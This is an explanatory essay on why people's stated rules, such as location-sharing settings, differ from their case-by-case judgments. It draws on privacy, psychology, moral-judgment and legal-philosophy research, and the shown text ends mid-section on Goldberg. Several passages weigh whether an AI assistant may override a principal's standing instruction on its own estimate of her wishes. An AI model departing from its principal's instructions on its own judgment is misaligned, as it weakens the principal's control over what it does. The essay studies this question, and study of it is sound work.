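# The gap between people's stated general rules and their case-by-case judgments

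## What the gap is and how it is measured

People often set rules for how software should handle future requests. A user of a location-sharing app might set the rule "my colleagues can see my location on weekdays from 8 to 6". On Tuesday at 11 a.m. she is at a hospital for a scan when a colleague opens the app to see whether she is free for lunch. The app shows her at the hospital, though she would have refused to share her location if the colleague had asked. On Thursday at 6:30 p.m. she is on a delayed train to a client dinner, and the colleague waiting at the station cannot see how far away she is, though she would gladly have told him.

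The app worked correctly both times, and she had not written the rule carelessly. She had ordinary working days in mind and did not think of hospital scans or late trains. Much the same happens to people who write email filters, program the lights and locks of a house, or state a moral principle and then balk at what follows from it. It matters for AI assistants too, since people now give them general instructions along with jobs such as answering mail. Studies of real users often find large mismatches between people's general rules and their judgments about particular cases.

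A *stated rule* is a general policy that a person puts into words or settings before the cases it covers arise. A *case judgment* is the person's verdict on one specific situation, such as the colleague looking for her at the hospital. A *mismatch* is a case in which the two differ. *Over-permitting* is a mismatch in which the rule allows what the person would refuse, as at the hospital. *Over-blocking* is the reverse, as on the train. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the rule matches the person's judgment.

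### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually collect rules from people, collect the same people's verdicts on concrete cases, apply the rules to those cases, and compare the results with the verdicts.

Some studies work out people's rules from their case-by-case judgments instead of asking for them. Kelley, Benisch and colleagues (2010), in *When Are Users Comfortable Sharing Locations with Advertisers?*, had 27 people at a university carry a tracking phone for three weeks. Once a day, each participant opened a web page listing the places where they had spent more than 15 minutes, and said whether they would have been comfortable sharing each one with advertisers during that time. The researchers then calculated the most accurate set of rules for each participant under each of six kinds of privacy setting, ranging from a single opt-in switch to a combination of places, hours and weekends.

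A recent version of the design lets people describe their preferences in their own words. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked smartphone users to write a short "privacy statement". It could be as loose as a remark about caring for privacy or as exact as a rule that only navigation apps get the phone's location. The participants also decided whether particular apps should get access to, for example, the camera, contacts or microphone, and a large language model (LLM) decided the same cases, using their statements as a guide. The data contain 307 statements and 14,682 decisions.

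Free text lets people state rules that a settings menu can't express, but a model then has to interpret those rules to apply them to cases. When the model and the person disagree, the statement may have left something out or the model may have misread it, and the agreement rate is the same either way. In both studies, the case-by-case judgments also had no real consequences for participants. Kelley's participants judged places they had really been, but no advertiser was tracking them. In most of their decisions, Groschupp's participants saw only the name of an app and the resource it requested. In the rest, fewer than a third, they had to imagine themselves in a described situation.

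An agreement rate also means little unless we know which rule was tested. It could be the rule the person first wrote, or the version they produced by editing its wording or settings after the researcher pointed out some mismatches. It could also be the best rule the language allows, which a researcher who already has all the verdicts can compute, as Kelley and colleagues did.

Suppose a woman's first rule matches her judgments in 70 of 100 cases, her revised rule in 78, and the best possible rule about days and hours in 85. No rule about days and hours can fix the remaining 15 mismatches, because such a rule can't distinguish a Tuesday at the hospital from a Tuesday at the office, though a setting that mentions places could. Her first rule also missed 15 cases that the best rule gets right. She could have expressed what she wanted in those cases using days and hours, but she did not find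 the words or did not think of the cases. Her revision fixed 8 of them.

Two of these scores tend to come out too high. The computed rule is fitted to the same verdicts used to score it, so its score shows what the rule language can express. A person writing rules for future cases will do worse. The revised rule's score is also inflated if the researcher tests it on the cases the person has just reviewed. Testing on new cases gives a fairer score but takes another round of the participants' time.

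### Why the agreement rate does not rank rules

In an invented example, a person receives 100 requests to see her location and wants to allow 30 of them. Her rule allows 25, including 18 of those 30. It over-permits 7 requests, over-blocks 12, and matches her judgment on the other 81. The rule "never allow" would over-block all 30 and match her judgment on the other 70.

Her own rule easily beats "never allow" on agreement, but most people don't consider the two kinds of mismatch equally bad. If wrongly allowing a request is ten times as bad for her as wrongly refusing one, her rule has a weighted error of 7 × 10 + 12 = 82, while "never allow" has 30, so she would have done better sharing nothing. A cautious rule that allows only 10 requests, all of them wanted, does better than either under this weighting, with an error of 20, although it agrees with her in fewer cases than her own rule.

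| Rule | Agrees (of 100) | Over-permits | Over-blocks | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own rule | 81 | 7 | 12 | 82 |
| Never allow | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A timid rule | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Her rule is better than "never allow" when a wrongly allowed request is less than 18/7 (about 2.6) times as bad as a wrongly refused one. At that ratio the two are equally good, and above it she should share nothing.

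Ratings collected by Kelley and colleagues offer a rough check on whether ten to one is a reasonable ratio. Participants rated how bad each mistake would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7. Disclosing a location to advertisers against the person's wishes averaged 4.74, and withholding one that the person would have shared averaged 1.67. Since 1 stands for no harm, a rough conversion subtracts 1 from each average, which gives 3.74 against 0.67, or between five and six to one. That is well above 2.6, but the figure is tentative because it comes from a rating scale and a couple of dozen people, mostly students. It also concerns advertisers, and the ratio might differ for a colleague or a sister.

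The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong disclosure, *c*, from 1 to 100 and recomputed the best rules at each value. Their score is the number of correct disclosures minus *c* times the number of wrong ones. In the invented example, with *c* at 10, her rule scores 18 − 70 = −52 and "never allow" scores 0. The earlier totals of 82 and 30 also differ by 52, because every wanted request that a rule fails to credit is one that it has over-blocked. The two methods therefore give the same comparison, but both need a stated value of *c*.

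The agreement rate also depends on how often the person wants to say yes. If she had wanted to allow only 5 of the 100 requests, the rule "never allow" would have matched her judgment in 95 cases without helping her decide how to share. An agreement rate of 81% could therefore be good or poor. To judge it, a reader needs at least the score of the best blanket rule on the same cases and separate counts of the two kinds of mismatch.

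### When people disagree with themselves

All of this treats the person's verdict as the right answer, but people do not always give the same verdict when they see the same case twice. The clearest measurements come from moral psychology. In the experiments behind *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and made the same choices in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, they changed their answers around 10 to 18% of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind and analysed the 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to keep participants from recognising them. On average, people changed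 their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

This limits how closely any rule can match a person's judgments. A fixed rule gives one answer to a given case, so at best it matches the answer the person gives most often. Keswani and colleagues measure stability by how often a person gives his or her most frequent answer, so by their figures no fixed rule could have agreed with these participants more than about 80 to 94% of the time, on average, on the repeated comparisons. A rule computed from a single round of verdicts can exceed this limit on that round by reproducing the person's departures from her usual answers, but it will then match the next round less well.

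Because of this ceiling, the invented figure of 81 may understate how well the rule matches the woman's usual answers. Suppose she departs from her usual answer one time in ten, at random. If *a* is the share of cases in which the rule matches her usual answer, the observed agreement is 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*). Setting this to 0.81 gives an *a* of about 0.89, so comparing the rule with her usual answers would leave about 11 mismatches instead of 19. A rule that always gave her usual answer would match her verdicts 90% of the time, whereas two of her own verdicts on the same case would match only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

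These percentages don't transfer directly to location sharing. The repeated comparisons ranged from easy to hard by design, and the requests a location rule handles may be a quite different mix. Choosing between two patients is also harder than deciding whether a colleague may see that you are at the office. Some participants came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random, so not all of the change was noise. When people have changed their minds, their old verdicts are the wrong standard for judging a rule, and a rule that doesn't match those verdicts may be better than one that does.

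People can also change their verdicts when they reconsider a case. Groschupp and colleagues returned to participants whose decisions had differed from the model's and showed them the model's reasons. In 49% of these cases, the participant now preferred the model's choice. The first verdicts may have been hasty and the model's reasons may have supplied something people had missed, or some people may have been swayed by a plausible explanation. The study's design cannot show which.

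### The privacy paradox is a different gap

Readers who know privacy research may take this gap for the "privacy paradox", the observation that people say they care about privacy but give their data away for very little. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, January 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents called themselves highly concerned about privacy and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card.

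The privacy paradox compares a general concern about privacy with what people actually disclose. A location-sharing rule such as "colleagues, weekdays, 8 to 6" gives an answer for every request, so it can be compared with a person's judgments in a hundred cases and the mismatches counted. This can't be done with "I care a lot about my privacy", which doesn't settle whether to give a shop an address. Disclosure also differs from a case judgment, because people may disclose information to get a discount, whereas a case judgment is their view of whether the request should go through. Someone could hand over her address for a loyalty card every week and still have a location rule that matches all her judgments.

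Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, doubts that the privacy paradox is really a paradox. One explanation for it is that people give in to the temptation of an immediate reward and would welcome a way to stop themselves. Cofone's explanation is that people cannot know what will happen to their data, so they prefer to keep their options open. To test this, he offered 357 people a $5 coffee voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with details of the website. When waiting was free, 22% waited. When waiting cost a dollar, 14% waited, and when choosing immediately cost a dollar, 61% waited.

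He concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment. The evidence is thinner than the 61% suggests, because someone who cared nothing for flexibility might also wait a week to collect an extra dollar. Not many more people paid a dollar to keep the choice open (14%) than to settle on privacy at once (10%). The distinction between flexibility and commitment is still useful for understanding stated rules. A person might want to be held to a rule because they fear temptation, or want to leave it open because they don't yet know what the cases will look like.

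### Which should an assistant follow?

Suppose the woman with the 8-to-6 rule now has an AI assistant answer requests for her location. She is its *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts, and her rule has become a *standing instruction*, a stated rule for the assistant to follow until she changes it. The colleague's request arrives on the Tuesday. Her instruction allows it, but from the scan in her calendar the assistant could work out that she would probably refuse. The assistant could check with her, but every question takes some of her attention, and she wrote the rule partly to avoid such questions. If it does not ask, it has to go by the rule or by its estimate of her verdict. On one view, her verdict on the case shows what she wants, and the rule is a rough summary that should give way. On another, the rule should prevail, because she chose it and can know in advance what it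 will do. On a third, neither is final, and she can revise either one in light of the other.

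## The view that case judgments show what people want

If someone asked the woman with the 8-to-6 rule why she would have refused her colleague on the Tuesday, she would probably answer that she was at a hospital and that her health is nobody's business at work. Her rule doesn't mention hospitals. On the view that case judgments show what people want, her preferences guide her answer when she faces a real request. The rule is only a report on those preferences, which she wrote earlier from what she supposed she cared about, and it can be wrong. Similarly, if a man says he drinks two cups of coffee a day but there are five empty cups on his desk every evening, we conclude that his report is wrong.

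This view depends on evidence that people are bad at describing what drives their judgments. Psychologists have collected a good deal of it since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to explain judgments they had already made. People state a rule before they make the judgments, so this evidence applies to stated rules only indirectly.

### Explanations that come from theories

The classic source, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

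On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people in this situation explain their choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by recalling how they chose. They cite a stocking's knit rather than its place on a table because only the knit seems a plausible reason for liking it. Similarly, someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody she strongly disliked had come.

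A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, described in the same paper, tested this idea. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb grades, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then estimated how much each of the five things had affected each rating. Because different readers saw different versions, the researchers could compare these estimates with the real effects.

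The estimates were accurate for intelligence, with a correlation of .94 between reported and real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were nearly useless for the other ratings, with correlations of −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility. A separate group of women, who had seen no file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. Their answers closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations between .77 and .99, and were likewise accurate for intelligence and inaccurate for the other ratings.

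The group without a file matters most for stated rules, because a person who writes a rule about location requests is in the same position. She has a brief description of a kind of case and has to work out how she would react to it. Even the women who had just made the judgment did no better than that group, so there is little reason to expect a rule written weeks in advance to do well. The good result for intelligence suggests that such a rule will be accurate when it rests on a correct shared theory. Everyone learns that good grades are a sign of intelligence, so relying on that theory gives the right answer. "Colleagues can see where I am during working hours" is also a shared convention, and it works on an ordinary day at the office, but it doesn't help with a hospital scan, which office conventions don't cover.

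One weakness of the study is that each correlation compares group averages for only five factors. Averages also can't show whether a particular woman was right about herself. One who thought the spilled coffee had put her off may have been correct, even if it had little effect on the group. Critics who reanalysed the data with other statistical tests concluded that the readers did have some access to how they had judged. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the earlier research selectively and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson themselves admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

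The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the most influential reply. They argued that what people tell a researcher is good evidence when they voice what they are attending to during a task, or recall it straight afterwards, but poor evidence when the question requires them to infer something they never attended to, such as a general reason behind a series of choices. Their argument defends a great deal of psychological research but not stated rules, which are generalisations about cases that haven't happened yet. It does suggest a better way to write a rule, which is to have the person talk through real requests one at a time and put the rule together from what she mentions.

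The stocking study is also a problem for the view it is supposed to support. The shoppers' explanations were wrong, but their choices didn't show what they wanted either, since nobody wants stockings because they were on the right. Nisbett and Wilson remark that people who knew about such an effect would try to overcome it. If an item's position on a table can produce a judgment, the order of requests on a screen might do so too, and some mismatches between a rule and a judgment will come from errors in the judgment.

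### Working out the weights from the judgments

Policy capturing is a way to describe how someone judges without asking her to explain her judgments. She rates many cases, each described by the same features, and a researcher uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce her ratings.

Suppose the woman rates 200 requests from colleagues on a scale from 0 (she would certainly refuse) to 10 (she would gladly allow it). Each request has three features, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent: whether it comes in working hours, whether the colleague is about to meet her, and whether she is somewhere private. The regression finds the starting value and the three weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings add up to as little as possible. In this invented example the result is

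rating = 5 + 1 × *hours* + 3 × *meeting* − 5 × *private*.

An ordinary request while she is at her desk gets 5 + 1 = 6. The Tuesday request gets 5 + 1 − 5 = 1, and the one from the delayed train gets 5 + 3 = 8. If each feature is present in half the requests, the sizes of the weights can be compared directly. Working hours then account for one ninth of their total, or 11%, the coming meeting for 33%, and the private place for 56%.

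The researcher now asks her to divide 100 points among the three features by how much each matters to her. She gives 60 to working hours and 20 to each of the others. Her rule mentions only working hours, so this answer fits it but not her ratings.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, used a related technique, analysis of variance, on two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors found in standard financial reports. Both did a substantial amount of what he called configural processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In the location example, working hours might matter a good deal when she is in an ordinary place and not at all when she is in a private one. To represent that, the equation above would need a term for the combination of hours and private place, and the researcher would need more ratings to estimate it.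 Some in the investment field had a practical reason to want this kind of description. They argued, as Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman recount in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, that if successful investors reason by intuition, someone has to make that intuition understandable to others.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971. Most of the judges were stockbrokers or clinical psychologists making diagnoses from personality test scores. In every study that allowed the comparison, the weights judges said they used differed seriously from the weights that regression recovered from their judgments. Judges typically overestimated how much they relied on minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on the two or three major ones.

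Nisbett and Wilson read the same studies and were more struck that nearly all of them had found some agreement between stated and recovered weights. They attributed this agreement to training, since clinicians and brokers learn explicit rules about which indicators to look at and could have recited them before seeing any cases. To test whether a broker knows anything about his own judgment beyond these rules, they suggested asking him which weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts his own judgments as well as his self-report does, the self-report is no evidence that he does.

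The two readings are compatible, since people may know roughly which features matter and still misjudge how much each one matters. For someone who sets rules, though, those weights can matter most. The woman surely knows that she cares about privacy and about people waiting for her at stations, but she gave these concerns too little weight to include them in the rule.

Reilly and Doherty qualified the pessimistic conclusion around 1990. They inferred student judges' weights from their judgments, then showed the students sets of weights that included their own and other people's. Many could pick out their own, although the weights they had stated beforehand matched the inferred ones poorly. So part of the failure may come from having to put numbers on one's priorities, which hardly anyone does outside a laboratory. A person who can't write down her rule may still recognize it, and she could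 then choose among candidate rules that someone else has drawn up from her past decisions.

Recovered weights can also be unreliable. If nearly all the woman's private appointments fall in working hours, her ratings give little information about which of the two features influenced her, and very different weights will fit almost equally well. A gap between stated and recovered weights can then be an artifact of the regression. When a simple equation does fit a judge's ratings well, it is itself a rule that she followed without writing it down. Such equations sometimes predict outcomes better than the judge does, which people who favour written rules take as evidence for their view.

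### Moral verdicts and the principles behind them

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed a "social intuitionist" model of moral judgment. In this model, a situation sets off a quick, automatic sense that something is right or wrong, which leads to a verdict. Reasoning usually comes afterwards, when the person has to defend the verdict to someone else. Those reasons may set off new intuitions in the listener, which makes the model social. Haidt thinks people only rarely reason their way to a moral verdict by themselves.

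His best-known evidence is what he calls moral dumbfounding. Interviewers told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it a secret and come to no harm. Most people who hear the story say at once that it was wrong, and many point to the danger of birth defects or emotional damage. When interviewers reminded the students that the story ruled out these harms, many gave up one reason after another but still said it was wrong.

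Royzman and colleagues (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that these people lacked reasons. In their studies, participants tended not to believe the assurance that the siblings would come to no harm. Someone who thinks sex between siblings is likely to end badly, whatever the story stipulates, has an ordinary reason for condemning it, though the interviewer refused to accept that reason.

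Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) make a different criticism in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. Participants who condemn the siblings need no principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex", which they can state but not justify. A person's stated rule may therefore fit her verdicts exactly even if she has no idea why she holds it, so this kind of dumbfounding is not evidence against her rule.

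Before testing whether people can state the principles they follow, researchers have to show that people follow them. Cushman and colleagues wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway railway car, and the man's body slows the car and saves five people further down the track. Frank pushes the man by hand to the same effect, so comparing him with Evan isolates physical contact. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the car onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Comparing him with Evan isolates the difference between using a man's death as a means and merely foreseeing it. In another story, Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever, which isolates the difference between acting and failing to act.

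The 332 participants took the test on a website and rated how permissible each act was on a seven-point scale. There were 18 pairs, six for each principle, and in 17 of them the average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction. Participants judged harm worse when someone caused it by acting, by physical contact, or as a means to an end. Later they saw up to five of their own pairs again, with the two stories side by side and a reminder of which one they had judged more permissible, and explained why their ratings differed. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if it did not state the principle being tested.

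| Principle | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intended harm is worse than a foreseen side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

So people can often put a principle into words, but how often depends on the principle. The weak result for intention is striking because the test was so easy. Both stories were on the screen, and they differed only in the respect that mattered. Someone who writes a rule in advance has no such pair to compare, so she has to imagine the contrast as well as describe it.

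Part of that weak result may be noise. Cushman and colleagues asked for explanations only where a participant's ratings had followed the principle, and in four of the six intention pairs the average difference was 0.3 points or less. With gaps that small, some participants will have rated one story higher by chance and then had no real difference to explain. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with the size of the difference held constant, and the results for the three principles still differed.

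Contact is the awkward result for the view that case judgments are the real preference. Many participants worked out that contact explained their ratings and then disowned the ratings. One admitted to having been "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and now found that view hard to justify. This person had made a case judgment, found the principle behind it and decided that the judgment was a mistake. If the verdict is the preference, then the participant is wrong about his or her own mistake, which is hard to accept. (People also go the other way and give up a principle when a case tells against it.)

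Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, surveyed a larger sample of about 5,000 visitors to the same website from 120 countries, most of them from the United States. Of those who judged the case first, 89% said that Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, may turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. Only 11% said that Frank may push a man off a footbridge to stop the train. The same pattern appeared in every group large enough to test, regardless of religion, education or age. The researchers then analysed the explanations of 597 people who had approved of Denise and disapproved of Frank. They set aside 267 that were blank or added facts to the story, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. They judged 70% of the other 330 insufficient. Some people cited a gut feeling, while others appealed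 to the number of lives saved in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other, without explaining why they had switched. People who had read some moral philosophy gave sufficient explanations somewhat more often, at 41% compared with 27% of the rest.

The researchers considered the objection that people might do better with more time, or with a list of principles to choose from. They answered that participants had all the time they wanted, and that choosing from a list could be an after-the-fact search for a principle that fits. That is a fair answer if the question is how the mind produced the verdict, but it matters less to someone who wants a good rule. If a person can reliably pick the principle that matches her verdicts, as Reilly and Doherty's judges could pick out their weights, she ends up with an accurate rule whether or not it describes how she reached them.

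Hauser and colleagues also compared two stories that differed only in whether the death was a means or a side effect. When separate groups judged them, 56% approved of the act when the death was a means and 72% when it was a side effect. Among people who judged both stories in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers. The researchers presume that seeing two such similar stories close together led people to answer them alike. They then wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and had answered it in line with the principle. After an average of 20 weeks, 207 of them judged the other story, and 33% gave a different answer from their first. Some of that third may have changed their minds about the act between the two sessions, as participants in the kidney studies did over two weeks.

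So even with the facts fixed, a person's verdict depends on which other cases she has just seen. On this view, we should trust verdicts over rules, but one person can have different verdicts on the same story depending on whether she sees it alone or beside a paired story. The same could happen with location requests. A woman may answer each request differently when it arrives than when she goes through the past week's requests on a Sunday evening. An advocate of case judgments has to choose between these answers, and the idea that verdicts reveal preferences gives no basis for choosing.

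Later work makes it even harder to infer people's values from their verdicts. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect how people represent nonmoral events, and gave evidence that the distinctions influence moral judgment through those representations. If so, a participant who judges Evan more harshly than Dennis may not care about the difference between means and side effects in itself. She may condemn Evan more because she sees him as having brought about the death in a fuller sense. Her verdict would then fit a principle that a researcher could write down, even though she had never cared about that principle for its own sake.

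### Particularism

The psychologists argue that people can't state the rules their judgments follow. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that sound moral judgments need not follow rules at all. His position, moral particularism, rests on the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. The fact that someone lent me a book is normally a reason to return it to them, but it is no reason if I find out they stole it from a library. The pleasure an act gives people usually counts in its favour, but a crowd's pleasure at a public execution makes the execution worse.

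The location example has the same structure. On the evening of the delayed train, the fact that the person asking is a colleague is the main reason to let him see where she is, since he is the one standing at the station. On the Tuesday, the same fact is the main reason not to. She might mind less if a stranger in another city learned she was at a hospital, because a stranger wouldn't mention it at a meeting. Any rule that gives "is a colleague" a fixed weight will get one of these cases wrong.

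Defenders of principles reply that Dancy has described the features too crudely. "They lent me the book" may count for returning it in one case and against it in another, but "they lent me the book and had a right to it" always counts in favour. They think a careful enough writer could list the conditions and end up with a principle that holds everywhere. Dancy doubts that the list ever has to end, since a new case may upset any set of conditions. A formula can capture the simpler kind of dependence, as Slovic showed when he described quantitatively how the weight stockbrokers gave one factor shifted with another. But he had only 11 factors, which he had chosen in advance, and people judging everyday cases have no such list.

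Whether the list of exceptions ever ends matters more to philosophers than to someone choosing privacy settings. A rule with ten exceptions that matches 95% of her judgments would suit her well, even if no finite rule could match them all. She needs to know how quickly the exceptions accumulate, and that requires evidence about particular kinds of decision.

Still, the two arguments lead to different remedies. If the woman merely lacks insight into her own judgments, someone else can study them and write her a better rule, much as policy capturing does, and an assistant could follow it. If Dancy is right about her preferences, no rule will be good enough in the hard cases, and the assistant has to estimate what she would decide about each request in its circumstances. Her standing instruction would be one piece of evidence, along with others such as the scan in her calendar.

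Particularism also sets a standard that much of the evidence fails to meet. Dancy trusts the verdict on a case when the person judging it can see what matters in the situation. The readers of the railway stories had only a paragraph to go on, and the smartphone users studied by Groschupp and colleagues mostly had only an app's name and its request. A verdict on "a navigation app asks for your location" covers many situations, and the same person would refuse in some of them. The verdict is therefore already a small general rule, and can go wrong for the same reasons that rules do. The woman's refusal at the hospital comes closer to Dancy's standard, because when she imagines the colleague opening the app, she knows where she is, why she is there and who is asking.

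## The view that the written rule should prevail

A defender of written rules can agree that the woman with the 8-to-6 rule had good reason to want an exception at the hospital. But one Friday at 9 p.m. a colleague messages to ask where she is. Refusing feels rude, so she switches sharing on, although she wrote the rule on a quiet Sunday partly to spare herself such moments. If the rule gives way whenever she wants an exception for reasons that seem good to her, it will give way on that Friday as well as at the hospital.

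### What makes a generalisation a rule

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer summarised the account of rules from his book *Playing by the Rules*. A rule usually has a justification, which it replaces with a category that is easier to apply. For example, only responsible people should drive, so the law sets a minimum age of 16. The category never fits the justification exactly. It is *over-inclusive* where it covers cases that the justification does not, such as a careful 15-year-old, and *under-inclusive* where it misses cases that the justification covers, such as a reckless adult. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, allows a bear.

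An over-inclusive rule blocks too much if it is a prohibition and permits too much if it is a permission. The woman's rule is a permission, which she presumably wrote so that colleagues could find her for work. It was over-inclusive on the Tuesday, when it permitted too much, and under-inclusive on the evening of the delayed train, when it blocked too much.

All generalisations have such gaps. For Schauer, a generalisation becomes a rule when people treat it as *entrenched*, meaning that the fact that it covers a case is a reason to apply it, even if the result is wrong by the standard of its own justification. Someone who uses "no dogs" only as a rule of thumb considers the reason for it and admits the guide dog, whereas someone who treats it as a rule has a reason to keep the guide dog out. Without some entrenchment a rule would make no difference, since people would do what they would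 have done anyway.

Schauer thinks that writers on law often overstate the value of predictability. He defends rules largely as a way to divide power between decision-makers, and also as a way to reduce error. On error, he argues that people who may set a rule aside when they think it mistaken will sometimes be wrong about that. If following the rule produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions and judging each case produces ten, then one of the six, however glaring, does not show that the rule is the worse procedure. Schauer compares rejecting the rule because of one such mistake to concluding, from a first throw of double six, that twelve is a likelier total than seven. The argument holds only where following the rule produces fewer mistakes, and he does not claim that it always does.

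The argument from power does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Schauer says that even if Congress could improve the Constitution by rewriting it, it would not follow that Congress should be allowed to. This argument is awkward to apply to privacy settings, because Schauer thinks rules have little or no role where the same person makes and applies them. If the woman can rewrite her rule while applying it, the rule does not constrain her.

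With an assistant, making the rule and applying it are separate again, since the woman makes the rule and the assistant applies it. Schauer's *asymmetry of authority* describes their position well. An official who sees that a rule gives a bad result may be right, given everything she knows, to break it. Whoever designed her job may be equally right to prevent her, if officials like her would make more mistakes in such cases by using their own judgment than by following the rule. Similarly, the assistant could have good reasons to hide the woman's location, and the woman could still have good reasons not to let it.

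Schauer thinks American law works by a compromise in which a rule holds unless there is a very strong reason against it. Officials take only "a glimpse, a peek" rather than searching for such reasons, and they depart from the rule only if one is obvious. An assistant working this way would notice the scan on her calendar if it had the calendar open to answer the request, but it would not search her email for reasons to refuse.

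Schauer describes a scheme that punishes only mistaken departures from a rule, but punishes them severely. How sure a person must be before departing then depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a justified departure gains 1 and a mistaken one loses 10. A person who is right with probability *p* should depart only if *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), which means being about 91% sure or more. If the gain and the loss were equal, being more than 50% sure would be enough.

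He adds that a person who narrows a rule seems to claim less authority than one who widens it. Under a rule against dogs, admitting a guide dog feels like a smaller step than turning away a pig. By that standard, an assistant could more readily hide the hospital visit than share the woman's location from the train at an hour she had excluded. Schauer warns that this ranking assumes a view about which errors are worse. It would suit the woman if, like Kelley's participants, she minds wrong disclosures more than wrong refusals.

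### Binding a later self

A person can also divide authority between her earlier and later selves. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who expect to want the wrong thing later and act now to prevent it. In his lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, he defines these as cases in which a person who could make an irreversible decision early would choose differently from how she knows she will choose when the time comes. His examples include spending binges, panic and stage fright.

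Schelling's *The intimate contest for self-command* opens with Ulysses, who has his men tie him to the ship so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster, who named a book after the episode in 1979, considered such *precommitment* an imperfect kind of rationality, since Ulysses knows he is not fully rational and uses the rope to do what a fully rational sailor could do without it.

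Schelling's advice favours strict rules. In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (1984) he recommends bright lines, clear definitions and qualitative rather than quantitative limits, and adds, "Permit no exceptions." He also suggests delay rules, which require a person to give notice before a relapse and allow them to withdraw it. If changes to the woman's settings took effect only the next morning, she could truthfully tell her colleague on the Friday that she was unable to switch sharing on, and by the next morning she might no longer want to.

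In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004) offer a reason for being so strict. People remember their motives poorly, so they judge their own willpower from their past actions. A lapse then becomes a precedent that weakens restraint the next time. Even an exception made for an excellent reason can do the same damage once the person has forgotten the reason.

Precommitment makes sense when people can predict that their judgment will be worse later. On the Friday, the woman knows little more than she did on the Sunday, but the pressure on her has changed. On the Tuesday, at the hospital, she knows something new. The argument therefore supports the rule on the Friday but not on the Tuesday, though a person under pressure can usually find some new fact to point to.

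This argument also applies oddly to an assistant, which is not embarrassed to refuse a colleague. If the woman wrote the rule to hold out against pressure, the assistant would have to resist her own request for an exception at 9 p.m. Some people would welcome that, since approvals given at a prompt can go beyond what the task needs. But few people in Cofone's voucher experiment paid to settle a privacy choice at once, and an assistant has little reason to assume that its principal wants to be bound unless she has said so.

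### When a formula beats the person it copies

Even people who are neither tempted nor tired answer the same question differently on different days, and this alone can make a rule better than the person it came from. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile from least to most psychotic. Without using the diagnoses, Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, as in policy capturing, by finding the 11 weights, one for each scale of the test, that best reproduced them. He then compared both the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

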